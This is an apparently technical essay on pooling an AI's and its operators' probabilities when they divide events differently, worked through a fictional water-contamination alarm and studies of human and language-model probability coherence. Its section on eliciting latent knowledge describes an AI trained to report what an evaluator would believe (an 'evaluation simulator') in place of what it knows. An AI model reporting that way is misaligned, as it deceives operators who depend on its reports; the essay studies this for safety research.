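# Pooling the probabilities of an AI and its operators when they divide events differently

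## Why an AI's probability and its operators' probability may not be about the same event

Opinion pooling combines probabilities from several sources, which may be people, statistical models or AI systems, into a single set of probabilities. The result may summarize the sources' views or serve as the basis for a decision. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) begins with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The simplest way to pool these probabilities is to take their arithmetic mean, which is 50%.

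The mean makes sense here because all three epidemiologists answered the same question. Standard pooling rules assume this. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) starts from two numbers about "the same yes/no question", and its applications include panels of AI models that judge an answer. Elkin and Pettigrew assume for most of their survey that every source assigns probabilities to exactly the same propositions, but then concede that in practice this fails more often than it holds.

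There is particular reason to doubt that an AI and its operators assign probabilities to the same event. Operators assign probabilities to propositions they can state in a sentence. An AI's computation may instead use internal concepts, which are distinctions it makes whether or not people have a word for them.

### The water-network scenario

Suppose an alarm sounds in a city's water network. The operators on duty assign a probability to F, the proposition that the water is contaminated. An AI that helps to run the network has to choose among actions such as closing a valve, warning the public, taking a sample or waiting. It picks the action with the highest expected value, which it calculates by multiplying the value of the action's outcome in each possible situation by the probability of that situation and adding up the products. To use the operators' judgement, the AI must pool their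 probability with its own. But the situations in its calculation may be more specific than F, or may divide the possibilities along different lines.

The scenario is fictional, but utilities do use alarms of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013) reports tests of five programs that monitor readings such as chlorine, acidity and conductivity and raise an alert when water quality looks anomalous. Someone injecting a contaminant can cause an anomaly, but so can a burst main or an upset at the treatment plant. Large swings in the readings also have harmless causes, such as changes in demand, and faulty sensors produce wrong readings. Because an alert means only that the readings look anomalous, staff then follow a procedure to decide whether contamination is possible.

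### Events, agendas and partitions

An event, or proposition, is a set of possible situations. For example, F is the set of all situations in which the water is contaminated. A source's credence in an event is the probability it assigns to that event, and its agenda is the list of events it assigns probabilities to. The operators' agenda might contain F, "a main has burst", and the negations of both. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, require an agenda to include the negation of every event on it, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, allows any finite list.

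An agenda closed under "not", "and" and "or" is an algebra. If an algebra contains F and "a main has burst", it also contains "F and a main has burst", "F or a main has burst", and everything else one can build from these. An algebra generated by k logically independent events contains 2^(2^k) events, which is 16 when k is two, 256 when k is three, and more than four billion when k is five.

A partition divides the possibilities into cells of which exactly one is true. After the alarm, one natural partition has three cells:

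- contamination: the water is contaminated;
- harmless change: the water has changed but is not contaminated;
- false reading: the water has not changed, and the sensors are wrong.

Merging the last two cells gives a coarsening with two cells, F and not-F. Splitting contamination into "microbial" and "purely chemical" gives a refinement with four. When two sources use different partitions, their common refinement consists of every possible overlap between one source's cells and the other's.

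A set of credences is coherent if it is part of some full assignment that obeys the probability axioms. Operators who gave 0.3 to F and 0.4 to purely chemical contamination would be incoherent, because F holds whenever the contamination is purely chemical. Coherence can constrain a list of propositions even when none of them contains "and" or "or". In an example from Dietrich and List, an expert panel considers whether atmospheric carbon dioxide is above a threshold, whether Arctic summers are ice-free if it is, and whether they are in fact ice-free. The panel cannot coherently be certain of the first two and also certain that the third is false.

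### Linear and geometric pooling

Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic average for each event A. With two sources and weights w and 1 − w,

P(A) = w · P₁(A) + (1 − w) · P₂(A).

Geometric pooling works on the cells of a partition. For each cell c it takes a weighted geometric average and then rescales:

P(c) = P₁(c)^w · P₂(c)^(1−w) / S,

where S is the sum of the numerators over all cells, so that the results add up to one. The probability of a larger event is the sum over the cells that make it up. The rule needs at least one cell to which every source gives a positive probability, since otherwise S is zero.

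Suppose the operators and the AI both use the three-cell partition, with equal weights:

| | Contamination | Harmless change | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Linear pool | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Geometric average before rescaling | 0.346 | 0.387 | 0.173 |
| Geometric pool | 0.382 | 0.427 | 0.191 |

The unscaled geometric averages sum to 0.907, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. The two rules give slightly different results, and people have long disputed which is better. But both need a number from each source in every column.

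### How the two sides' events can fail to match

Sometimes one source gives a probability to an event and the other doesn't. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two climate scientists, Xia and Yoaav, who study sea level over the next ten years. Xia gives 0.1 to a rise of less than 1 cm and 0.3 to a rise of between 1 and 2 cm. Yoaav gives 0.5 to a rise of between 1 and 2 cm and 0.4 to a rise of more than 2 cm. Each leaves out one of the three events, but the probabilities must sum to one, so Xia is committed to 0.6 for a rise of more than 2 cm and Yoaav to 0.1 for a rise of less than 1 cm. Operators may leave much more open. If they give 0.3 to F and the AI tracks whether someone contaminated the water deliberately, they could consistently give deliberate contamination any probability from 0 to 0.3.

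A second mismatch arises when one source's cells subdivide the other's. In Pettigrew's example, a climate scientist gives a probability only to a rise of at least 60 cm by 2100, while a colleague gives separate probabilities to 60–80 cm, 80–100 cm and more than 100 cm. In the water network, the operators might give 0.3 to F while the AI gives 0.25 to microbial contamination and 0.15 to purely chemical contamination. The AI's two numbers add up to 0.4 for F, which one can pool with the operators' 0.3. But the AI can't tell from the operators' 0.3 how to divide it between the two kinds of contamination, and the decision may depend on that division. Boiling water kills microbes but does little about most chemicals, so the value of telling the public to boil their water depends on which kind of contamination it is.

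Partitions can also cross, so that neither source's cells are unions of the other's. Suppose the AI's computation separates disturbances that travel with the flow from those that stay at one monitoring station. Contaminants usually travel, as do harmless changes in the source water, but a contaminant that seeps into a dead-end pipe may affect only one station, as a broken sensor does. The common refinement therefore has four cells. If the operators give 0.3 to F and the AI gives 0.6 to "the disturbance travels", the probability that the water is contaminated and the disturbance travels could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, even if both numbers are right.

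*Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025) compares agents whose algebras have no particular relation to each other with speakers of "only partially translatable languages". It mentions two ways to proceed. One keeps only the events that all the agents have, like a conversation restricted to words that everyone understands. The other combines the vocabularies into one finer than any agent started with. Neither helps much in the crossing case. The operators' algebra and the AI's share only the certain event and the impossible event, which leave nothing to pool. The combined vocabulary has the four cells of the common refinement, but neither side has given a probability to any of them.

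The difference is harder to notice when both sides use the same word, as with CANARY, an alarm program that Sandia National Laboratories developed with EPA. A caption in Sandia Lab News describes a graph that shows the operator the probability that the water has been contaminated, but the software detects changes in water quality. *CANARY* (Hart, McKenna and colleagues, 2007) describes an early version that sounds an alarm when the output of a detection algorithm passes a threshold. The operator's window shows the location, time and severity of the "event" but not its cause. The threshold affects which moments count as events. In one sample run, raising it from 3.45 to 3.5 reduced correct detections from 25 to 24 and false alarms from 475 to 27. *An open-source workflow for identifying hydrodynamic water quality events in rivers* applies the same software to rivers, where an alarm means that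 at least one sensor signal departed from its baseline for a required time.

A program might correctly report a 0.9 probability of an "event", meaning a change in the water, while its operators correctly report 0.05 because they use the word to mean contamination. The average, 0.475, is a bad estimate of either probability.

Averaging can also give too low a probability. Suppose one source uses "contaminated" to mean contaminated by a microbe and gives a probability of 0.3, while the other means contaminated by a chemical and gives 0.8, and both could happen at once. The average is 0.55, but the probability that the water is contaminated by anything must be at least 0.8. Tammet and colleagues show how to calculate the probability that at least one of two events occurs. With these numbers, it is 0.86 if the events are independent and can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 if their relationship is unknown.

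### Two senses of "non-Boolean"

A Boolean agenda is an algebra, so in one sense a "non-Boolean" agenda is a list of events that is not closed under "and" and "or", though every proposition on it is still true or false. Dietrich and List's example is a committee that wants one probability for a blizzard and another for a rise in interest rates, but has no use for the probability that at least one of the two will happen. The committee may leave out the compound event because it is of no interest, or because its members cannot estimate its probability, which would require knowing how the two events depend on each other as well as how probable each one is.

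In the other sense, the word describes a concept that applies by degree. Water can be more or less cloudy, and an AI's internal concept may take a value such as 0.7 on a scale of abnormality. That value is not a probability, since the AI might have measured it exactly. Dietrich and List point out a similar ambiguity in numbers attached to statements of the form "x is better than y", which can be probabilities about the correct ranking or vague preferences. Choosing a cut-off turns a degree into an event, since "abnormality is above 0.6" is true or false in each situation, but a different cut-off gives a different event.

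Numbers that measure strength of evidence can also be mistaken for probabilities. On the confidence scale that Tammet and colleagues describe, 0.5 means that there is no information either way. An operator who read it as the probability of F would conclude that the water was as likely to be contaminated as not.

### Why averaging the available numbers fails

Faced with gaps, one might average whatever numbers there are for each event and leave it at that. Pettigrew shows what goes wrong with a partition into X, Y and Z. Read X as contamination, Y as harmless change and Z as false reading, and suppose that the AI has given all three probabilities and the operators only two:

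| | X | Y | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Operators | 0.2 | 0.6 | none given | |
| Average of available numbers | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |

Both sources are coherent and the result is not. The averages for X and Y reflect both sources, while the figure for Z is the AI's alone. Yet the operators' numbers for X and Y leave exactly 0.2 for Z. Averaging that with the AI's 0.5 would have given 0.35, and the total would have been one. (Dividing everything by 1.15 also brings the total to one, but it still ignores the operators' 0.2.)

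The surplus can lead an AI that chooses by expected value to pick the worse action. It would value an action worth 100 whichever cell is true at 15 + 50 + 50 = 115. It would then prefer that action to one with a guaranteed value of 110, if it had assessed the second action without splitting it into cells.

Pettigrew gives another case, in which the agendas overlap in content but share no event, so there is nothing to average. One source gives only a probability of 0.2 for "X or Y", and the other gives only 0.3 for "Y or Z". In the water network, the operators would give 0.2 to a real change in the water, and the AI would give 0.3 to the water not being contaminated. Keeping both numbers unchanged is again incoherent. At least one of the two events must be true, so their probabilities must sum to at least 1, but here they sum to 0.5. Rescaling is not possible either, because it requires a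 probability for each of the three cells, and neither source has supplied all three.

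## Recording which events each source's reports are about

Before comparing two probabilities, one has to record the exact event each refers to. This takes more than the wording of the question, because people's answers also depend on which other possibilities the question lists, and a language model's answer depends on how one obtains the number. For an AI, the record covers only outward reports, such as a percentage in its reply or the probabilities it gives to possible replies. Finding out which concepts its network uses takes other evidence.

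### How the listed categories change people's answers

When people divide probability among several categories, they tend towards an equal split over whatever categories the question lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suggest that people start from the equal split (an "ignorance prior") and then adjust too little for what they know.

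*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes two of the experiments. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society estimated how many members the society would have in five years. All of them saw five ranges, but half saw only one range above 1,000 and the other half saw four. In the second experiment, business students who had studied probability estimated where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. For each index, some students saw a single range for "4,000 or below" and others saw those values split into three ranges. The table gives the median probability of each event, added up over ranges where necessary.

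| Who judged what | Event offered as one range | Same event offered as several |
|---|---|---|
| Society members: more than 1,000 members | 12% (1 range of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) |
| Students: NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) |
| Students: Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) |

The Jakarta medians exactly match an equal split. The median student rated their knowledge of that index at 0 out of 10, compared with 7 for the NASDAQ.

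*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted sum of the person's support for the event and an equal prior. A simple version is

judged probability = (1 − λ) · s + λ · k/n,

where s is the probability the person would give on their evidence alone, n is the number of categories on offer, k is the number of them that make up the event, and λ is the weight of the equal split. One can estimate λ from each row of the table by dividing the difference between the two medians by the difference in k/n. This gives 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 for the society's members, 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the Jakarta index. These are rough figures, since different people saw the different lists, but they suggest that even specialists give the equal split noticeable weight.

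Suppose an operator's evidence in the water network supports a probability of 0.3 for contamination, and λ is 0.25. A form that lists contamination beside four harmless causes would produce 0.75 · 0.3 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.275. With the same evidence, a form that lists four kinds of contamination and one entry for everything harmless would produce 0.425.

Wording can have this effect even without a list. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked one group of students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and the median answer was 30%. They asked another group for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven, and the median was 15%.

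Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated this and related experiments with 603 Americans. The medians for the Sunday question were 24% and 15%, and the difference in means was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with an estimated 0.55 in the corresponding original study. On a weather question where the event covered five of the seven days, the wording that suggested seven possibilities raised the median from 60% to 71%, as the theory predicts. The effect also appeared when participants had some evidence. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave the candidate a median chance of 70% under one wording and 50% under the other. But there was no clear effect on a question about share prices, and no consistent effect when participants chose between bets. The bias in stated probabilities therefore seems real but smaller than the first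 experiments suggested, and it is less clear that it affects decisions.

### Unpacking an event into its parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, give a broader account, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the strength for its alternative, the judged probability of H is

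s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

"Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as "death from an accident", but the longer description may bring more to mind. Suppose support is 3 for contamination and 7 for its absence, so the judged probability of contamination is 3/10, or 0.3. If a list of ways in which water becomes contaminated raises the support for contamination to 4.5, the judged probability becomes 4.5/11.5, or 0.39. Describing the absence of contamination in more detail lowers the probability by raising the support for absence. Support theory also predicts that judgments of an event and its complement add up to about one, while separate judgments of three or more exclusive possibilities add up to more than one.

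In an experiment with 32 men experienced in planning searches, those who first considered five ways a missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person had left it. They were no better informed than the men who had instead considered ways the person could still be in the area.

But naming an event's parts may not be enough to change its reported probability. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report a test in which people judged the probability that a business school other than Wharton would top the next ranking. Rewording the event as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" did not raise the probability, but asking for a separate probability for each school raised the total. The obvious candidates presumably came to mind either way, so the chapter takes these results as evidence for the ignorance prior. A record should therefore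 show whether a probability was given for a whole list or added up from separate probabilities.

### Do language models' probabilities fit together?

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran similar tests on Jev, an AI system from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not, and whether one of the other two does. For Qwen, they used the probability that the first word of the reply would be "yes", and for some questions they also had the model write out a probability.

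| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of P(label) + P(not label) | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| P("either of the other two") minus P("not this one") | −0.050 | −0.063 | not asked |

Jev's three probabilities add up to more than one, as people's tend to. Qwen's first-word probabilities add up to less than one, and in 196 of 480 pairs Qwen favoured "no" for both a label and its negation. In the last row, naming the parts of an event slightly lowered its probability in both systems, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Jev's probability for a label also changed by 0.09 on average when the question offered all three labels as a choice instead of asking about one. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different forms of question in one decision rule.

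Some language models do much better on an event and its complement. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked for the probabilities that Donald Trump and Joe Biden would win the same state. The sum of the two answers differed from one by 0.248 on average for people and by 0.00004 for GPT-5. But this check is easy, and a system that passes it can fail others. Jev's error over three labels, for instance, was about twice its error over a label and its negation.

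A harder check compares a direct answer with one calculated from cases. If z ranges over the possible explanations of some records, then P(X) should equal the sum of P(z) · P(X given z). In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for each of these quantities in separate calls. On 90 items, the two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 in log-odds, which is about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth.

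Potash worded some items three ways to see whether the gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's appeared under some wordings and not others, so averaging several answers would shrink it. Gemini's more often stayed the same under all three wordings, and asking again would not remove it.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divided a stock's possible next-day return into four ranges and asked models for the probability of each of the 14 non-trivial events that can be built from them, using a separate session for each event. In one run, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bought a bet on each range and sold one on the combination at the model's prices would profit whatever happened. The guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest change that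 would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the probability that changes most. Over 100 combinations of stock and day, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days increased this average, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold.

Errors can be far larger when a model isn't told what the alternatives are. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes a system in which four model components each estimated the probability that the largest US AI share offering of 2026 would come from a different sector. The sectors covered every possibility, but no component was given the full list, and their estimates added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

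Listing the alternatives does not guarantee consistency either. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tests vision models by merging some of a question's options and comparing the merged option's probability with the sum of the probabilities those options had in the original question. In the smallest model, with 0.85 billion parameters, the average violation was 0.16 on questions where the model's top probability was below 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average to 0.29, while a method called CORE lowered it to 0.08.

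### From strings of words to meanings

One can also get a probability from an AI without asking it for a number. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a phrase's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole phrase. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) uses the phrase "urgent review" as an example.

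The result is the probability that the model will write the phrase, not the probability that the phrase is true. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that a model divides its probability among all the possible next tokens, so acceptable continuations compete with each other. If "contaminated" and "polluted" each get 0.45, the 0.45 for "contaminated" does not imply that the water is probably clean.

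The usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing:

1. Put the question to the model many times, with its random sampling on, and keep the answers.
2. Group two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model can judge this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the different answers in each group, or count what share of the samples falls into it.

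Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this procedure in a 2024 paper in *Nature* to calculate "semantic entropy", −Σ p log p over the groups. It is high when a model's answers have many different meanings, and they used it to detect questions on which a model was likely to make up an answer.

Suppose the AI in the water network answers the question "What set off the alarm?" as follows:

| Answer | Probability |
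|---|---|
| A faulty sensor | 0.34 |
| Contamination | 0.22 |
| The water is contaminated | 0.16 |
| A burst main | 0.12 |
| E. coli in the water | 0.10 |
| Unclear | 0.06 |

"Contamination" and "the water is contaminated" mean the same thing here, and their combined probability is 0.38. Grouping them makes contamination the most probable answer, ahead of "a faulty sensor", which leads when each wording is counted separately. Grouping also lowers the entropy from 2.4 to 2.0 bits.

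The E. coli answer stays in its own group, because it entails contamination but contamination does not entail E. coli. A comparison of the AI's answers with the operators' probability for F, the proposition that the water is contaminated, should include the E. coli answer, which brings the total to 0.48. Mutual entailment groups answers with the same meaning, but F may cover several groups. Even 0.48 is not quite a probability of F, since a burst main could have set off the alarm while the water was also contaminated. Asking "Is the water contaminated?" would avoid that problem.

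More recent work fixes the categories in advance. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "semantic coarsening" for adding up the probabilities of the answers in each category. It keeps a separate entry for "unexpressed mass", the probability of answers that fit no category. In the example, this is the 0.06 for "unclear". Leaving it out and rescaling the rest would raise 0.48 to 0.51. Fixed categories suit pooling better than groups formed afterwards, because one can choose them to match the operators' propositions.

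The probability that a model writes a statement still has to be converted into a probability that the statement is true. A model might write "contamination" every time because it is the likeliest cause, even if the evidence gives it a probability of only 0.7. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* and *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* both use a separate set of cases with known reference probabilities. They estimate how the model's totals for each meaning depend on the reference probabilities, then invert that relationship for new cases. The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the new cases resemble the old ones. The second paper also reports the remaining uncertainty along with the corrected figure.

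### What to write down for each number

The record can be modelled on a forecasting question. The prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives an event's title, its closing time, the text of the rule that will settle it and the exact list of outcomes, and includes an instruction not to add any. The rule is a resolution criterion, which specifies what observation will count as the event having happened.

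Suppose that both the operators and the AI answered the question "Is the water at station 12 contaminated?" Their records might look like this:

| | Operators | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Event | The water contains a contaminant at an unsafe level | The water differs from its normal state |
| Resolution criterion | A laboratory finds an unsafe level in a sample | Two sensors stay outside their normal range for 20 minutes |
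| Time window | At 14:00 | At any time from 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Alternatives offered | Harmless change, false reading | "No" |
| How one got the number | A percentage on a form | Share of 100 sampled answers |

The last row is there because Qwen's first-word and written probabilities differ so much. Keeping the source's reasons also helps. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts 0.40 and 0.50 for two related election outcomes, and the two forecasts cannot both be right. They may rest on different evidence, and anyone who later wants to reconcile them will need that evidence.

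Small differences in the other rows can change the correct answer considerably. If the probability of contamination is 0.3 and the laboratory detects 80% of contaminated samples, with no false positives, the probability that it will report contamination is only 0.24. For time windows, suppose two sources agree that the chance of another alarm is 0.1 in each hour, independently of the other hours. A source that has the next hour in mind should report 0.1, and one that has the next six hours in mind should report 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47.

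### Signs that two sources read a sentence differently

A difference between two numbers is not by itself a sign of a different reading. Sources disagree about the facts, and rewording alone moves a model's answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, two descriptions of the same event got probabilities that differed by 0.06 on average from Jev and 0.11 from Qwen. Some other observations are more telling:

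- **The sources classify settled cases differently.** One can describe past alarms whose causes are known and ask each source whether the water was contaminated. If both know all the relevant facts, what they disagree about is the meaning of the word.
- **The same news moves them in opposite directions.** A report of a burst main gives the operators a harmless explanation for the readings, so they lower their probability of contamination. An AI that takes "contaminated" to mean "changed" should raise its own.
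- **The gap closes once the question includes a resolution criterion.** If neither source has learned anything about the water from the criterion, they were probably answering different questions before.
- **A source gives a part more probability than the whole.** An AI might give 0.4 to "there is E. coli in the water" and 0.2 to "the water is contaminated". One can then ask whether water with E. coli in it counts as contaminated. If the AI answers "no", it is using the word for something narrower, perhaps only chemicals. If it answers "yes", its probabilities are incoherent.

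## Judging whether an AI's internal concepts can be translated into operators' propositions

Operators cannot tell from a record of an AI's reports which distinctions its network makes, though its choice between closing a valve and warning the public may depend on them. Pooling probabilities over these distinctions requires knowing whether the operators' propositions correspond to anything in the network. In the best case, the state of the AI's internal concepts would settle whether F, the proposition that the water is contaminated, is true, so the AI's probabilities for those states would determine a probability for F.

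### When two agents must share a variable

Two agents can make exactly the same predictions using quite different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can still be sure that its variable is a function of the other's.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of values. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity the agent does not observe directly. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Whether one latent variable can be translated into the other depends on two conditions.

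A variable Λ satisfies mediation if the observations are independent once one knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A die's bias mediates between its rolls in this way. Earlier rolls help predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias.

A variable Λ satisfies redundancy if each observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches from a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because either patch shows it.

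Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions of the gas. Either one is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and once the temperature is known, learning one state gives almost no further information about the other.

The theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any mediating variable that Bob might use. The proof is short in the exact case:

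1. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ_A, so they always equal each other.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they do not vary. Once Λ_B is fixed, Λ_A is therefore fixed too.

Alice has this guarantee only if her variable meets the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ as his variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her variable would have to be a function of X₂ as well. A variable that fails the condition may still happen to be a function of Bob's, but Alice would have to know more about Bob's model to tell.

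In pooling, the operators correspond to Alice and the AI to Bob. If the operators' variable is a natural latent and the AI's internal variable mediates between the same observations, the AI's variable determines the operators' variable. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

### How much error the theorem allows

Real variables usually meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy. If Bob's variable falls short of mediation by ε_med bits, and each observation alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

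Their numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches will have the same median unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. For a variable with two values, the probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the uncertainty in bits, so that person would guess the median wrong at most about 6% of the time.

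The bound is less helpful when each observation is noisy. Suppose there is a 50% probability that the water in a main has changed, and each of two stations gives a reading that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the water has changed. The bound is therefore 0.94 bits, which guarantees little, because a variable with two values never has more than one bit of uncertainty. If each station takes five readings with independent errors, the uncertainty falls to 0.04 bits and the bound to 0.09. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way, such as by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each. But grouping doesn't help if a broken sensor repeats the same error in all five readings.

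### Where the theorem does not reach

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent given that shared value. Two readings that only tend to rise and fall together do not meet this condition. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents where something stays fixed while everything else gets scrambled, as in a gas or a random process with one component that hardly changes.

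Suppose the readings show perfectly whether the water has changed, but 30% of changes are contamination and produce the same readings as the rest. When the water has changed, the readings still leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty about F. Redundancy therefore fails, and an AI could predict every reading without any internal variable that separates contamination from harmless change. Redundancy could hold if X₁ and X₂ were instead laboratory analyses of two samples from the same main, because either might reveal a contaminant. So whether the theorem applies to a proposition depends on which observations are used.

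The theorem also assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities of the observations, although sources whose probabilities need pooling often disagree. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, but in the exact case Λ_A is a function of X₁, so agents who agree on the probabilities of X₁ must also agree on those of Λ_A. Their probabilities for Λ_A will differ and need pooling only if one agent later learns something the other does not, as when the operators hear from a repair crew.

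However, steps 1 to 3 of the proof work whatever probabilities Bob gives to the observations, as long as he is certain that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal. For example, the operators could give a change in the water a probability of 0.3 and the AI could give it 0.6, and the translation would still hold if both accepted that either station would reveal a change. In the approximate case, the size of the errors depends on each agent's probabilities, so disagreement can weaken the guarantee.

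### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Even if an AI's concepts can be translated, its operators still have to obtain the information. In a 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train an AI to report what it knows, whatever form the knowledge takes inside it, including facts that people cannot check. One difficulty is that the AI may learn to give the answers a human evaluator would believe. Another, which they called ontology mismatch, is that its concepts may not correspond to human ones.

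*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a negative result about the first difficulty. It calls an answer honest if it is the most probable answer under the AI's own model. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator believes.

Suppose the water-network AI learns from past alarms, with a laboratory's findings as the correct answers. An AI that reports whether the water is contaminated and an AI that predicts the laboratory's finding will get the same score as long as the laboratory is right. They differ only when the water contains a contaminant that the laboratory cannot detect. If the training method selects for performance alone, it may produce either AI, even if the laboratory never made a mistake during training. If the laboratory did make mistakes that an AI could learn to predict, such as always missing a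 certain chemical, every AI that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator.

The result for error-free training shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It covers only training that depends on the AI's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the network itself.

It also leaves ontology mismatch open. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They say they set mismatch aside, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. Their definition of honesty doesn't cover that case, because the AI has no probabilities for the variable. The theorem therefore does not show whether training could succeed when the AI and its operators have different concepts. Different concepts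 seem unlikely to make the task easier, but that would need a separate argument.

### Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

The way babies learn words is everyday evidence that minds in the same world form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have a short list of likely meanings before they hear it.

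*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, makes the best-known claim of this kind about AI. It proposes that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To measure this similarity, researchers give two networks the same items and compare the two arrangements of points.

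Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They found that the usual similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the image-text pairs so that images no longer matched their texts, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

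The correction removed much of the apparent convergence. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But for a measure based on which ten items are closest to each item, it stayed near 0.85. More capable models were more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

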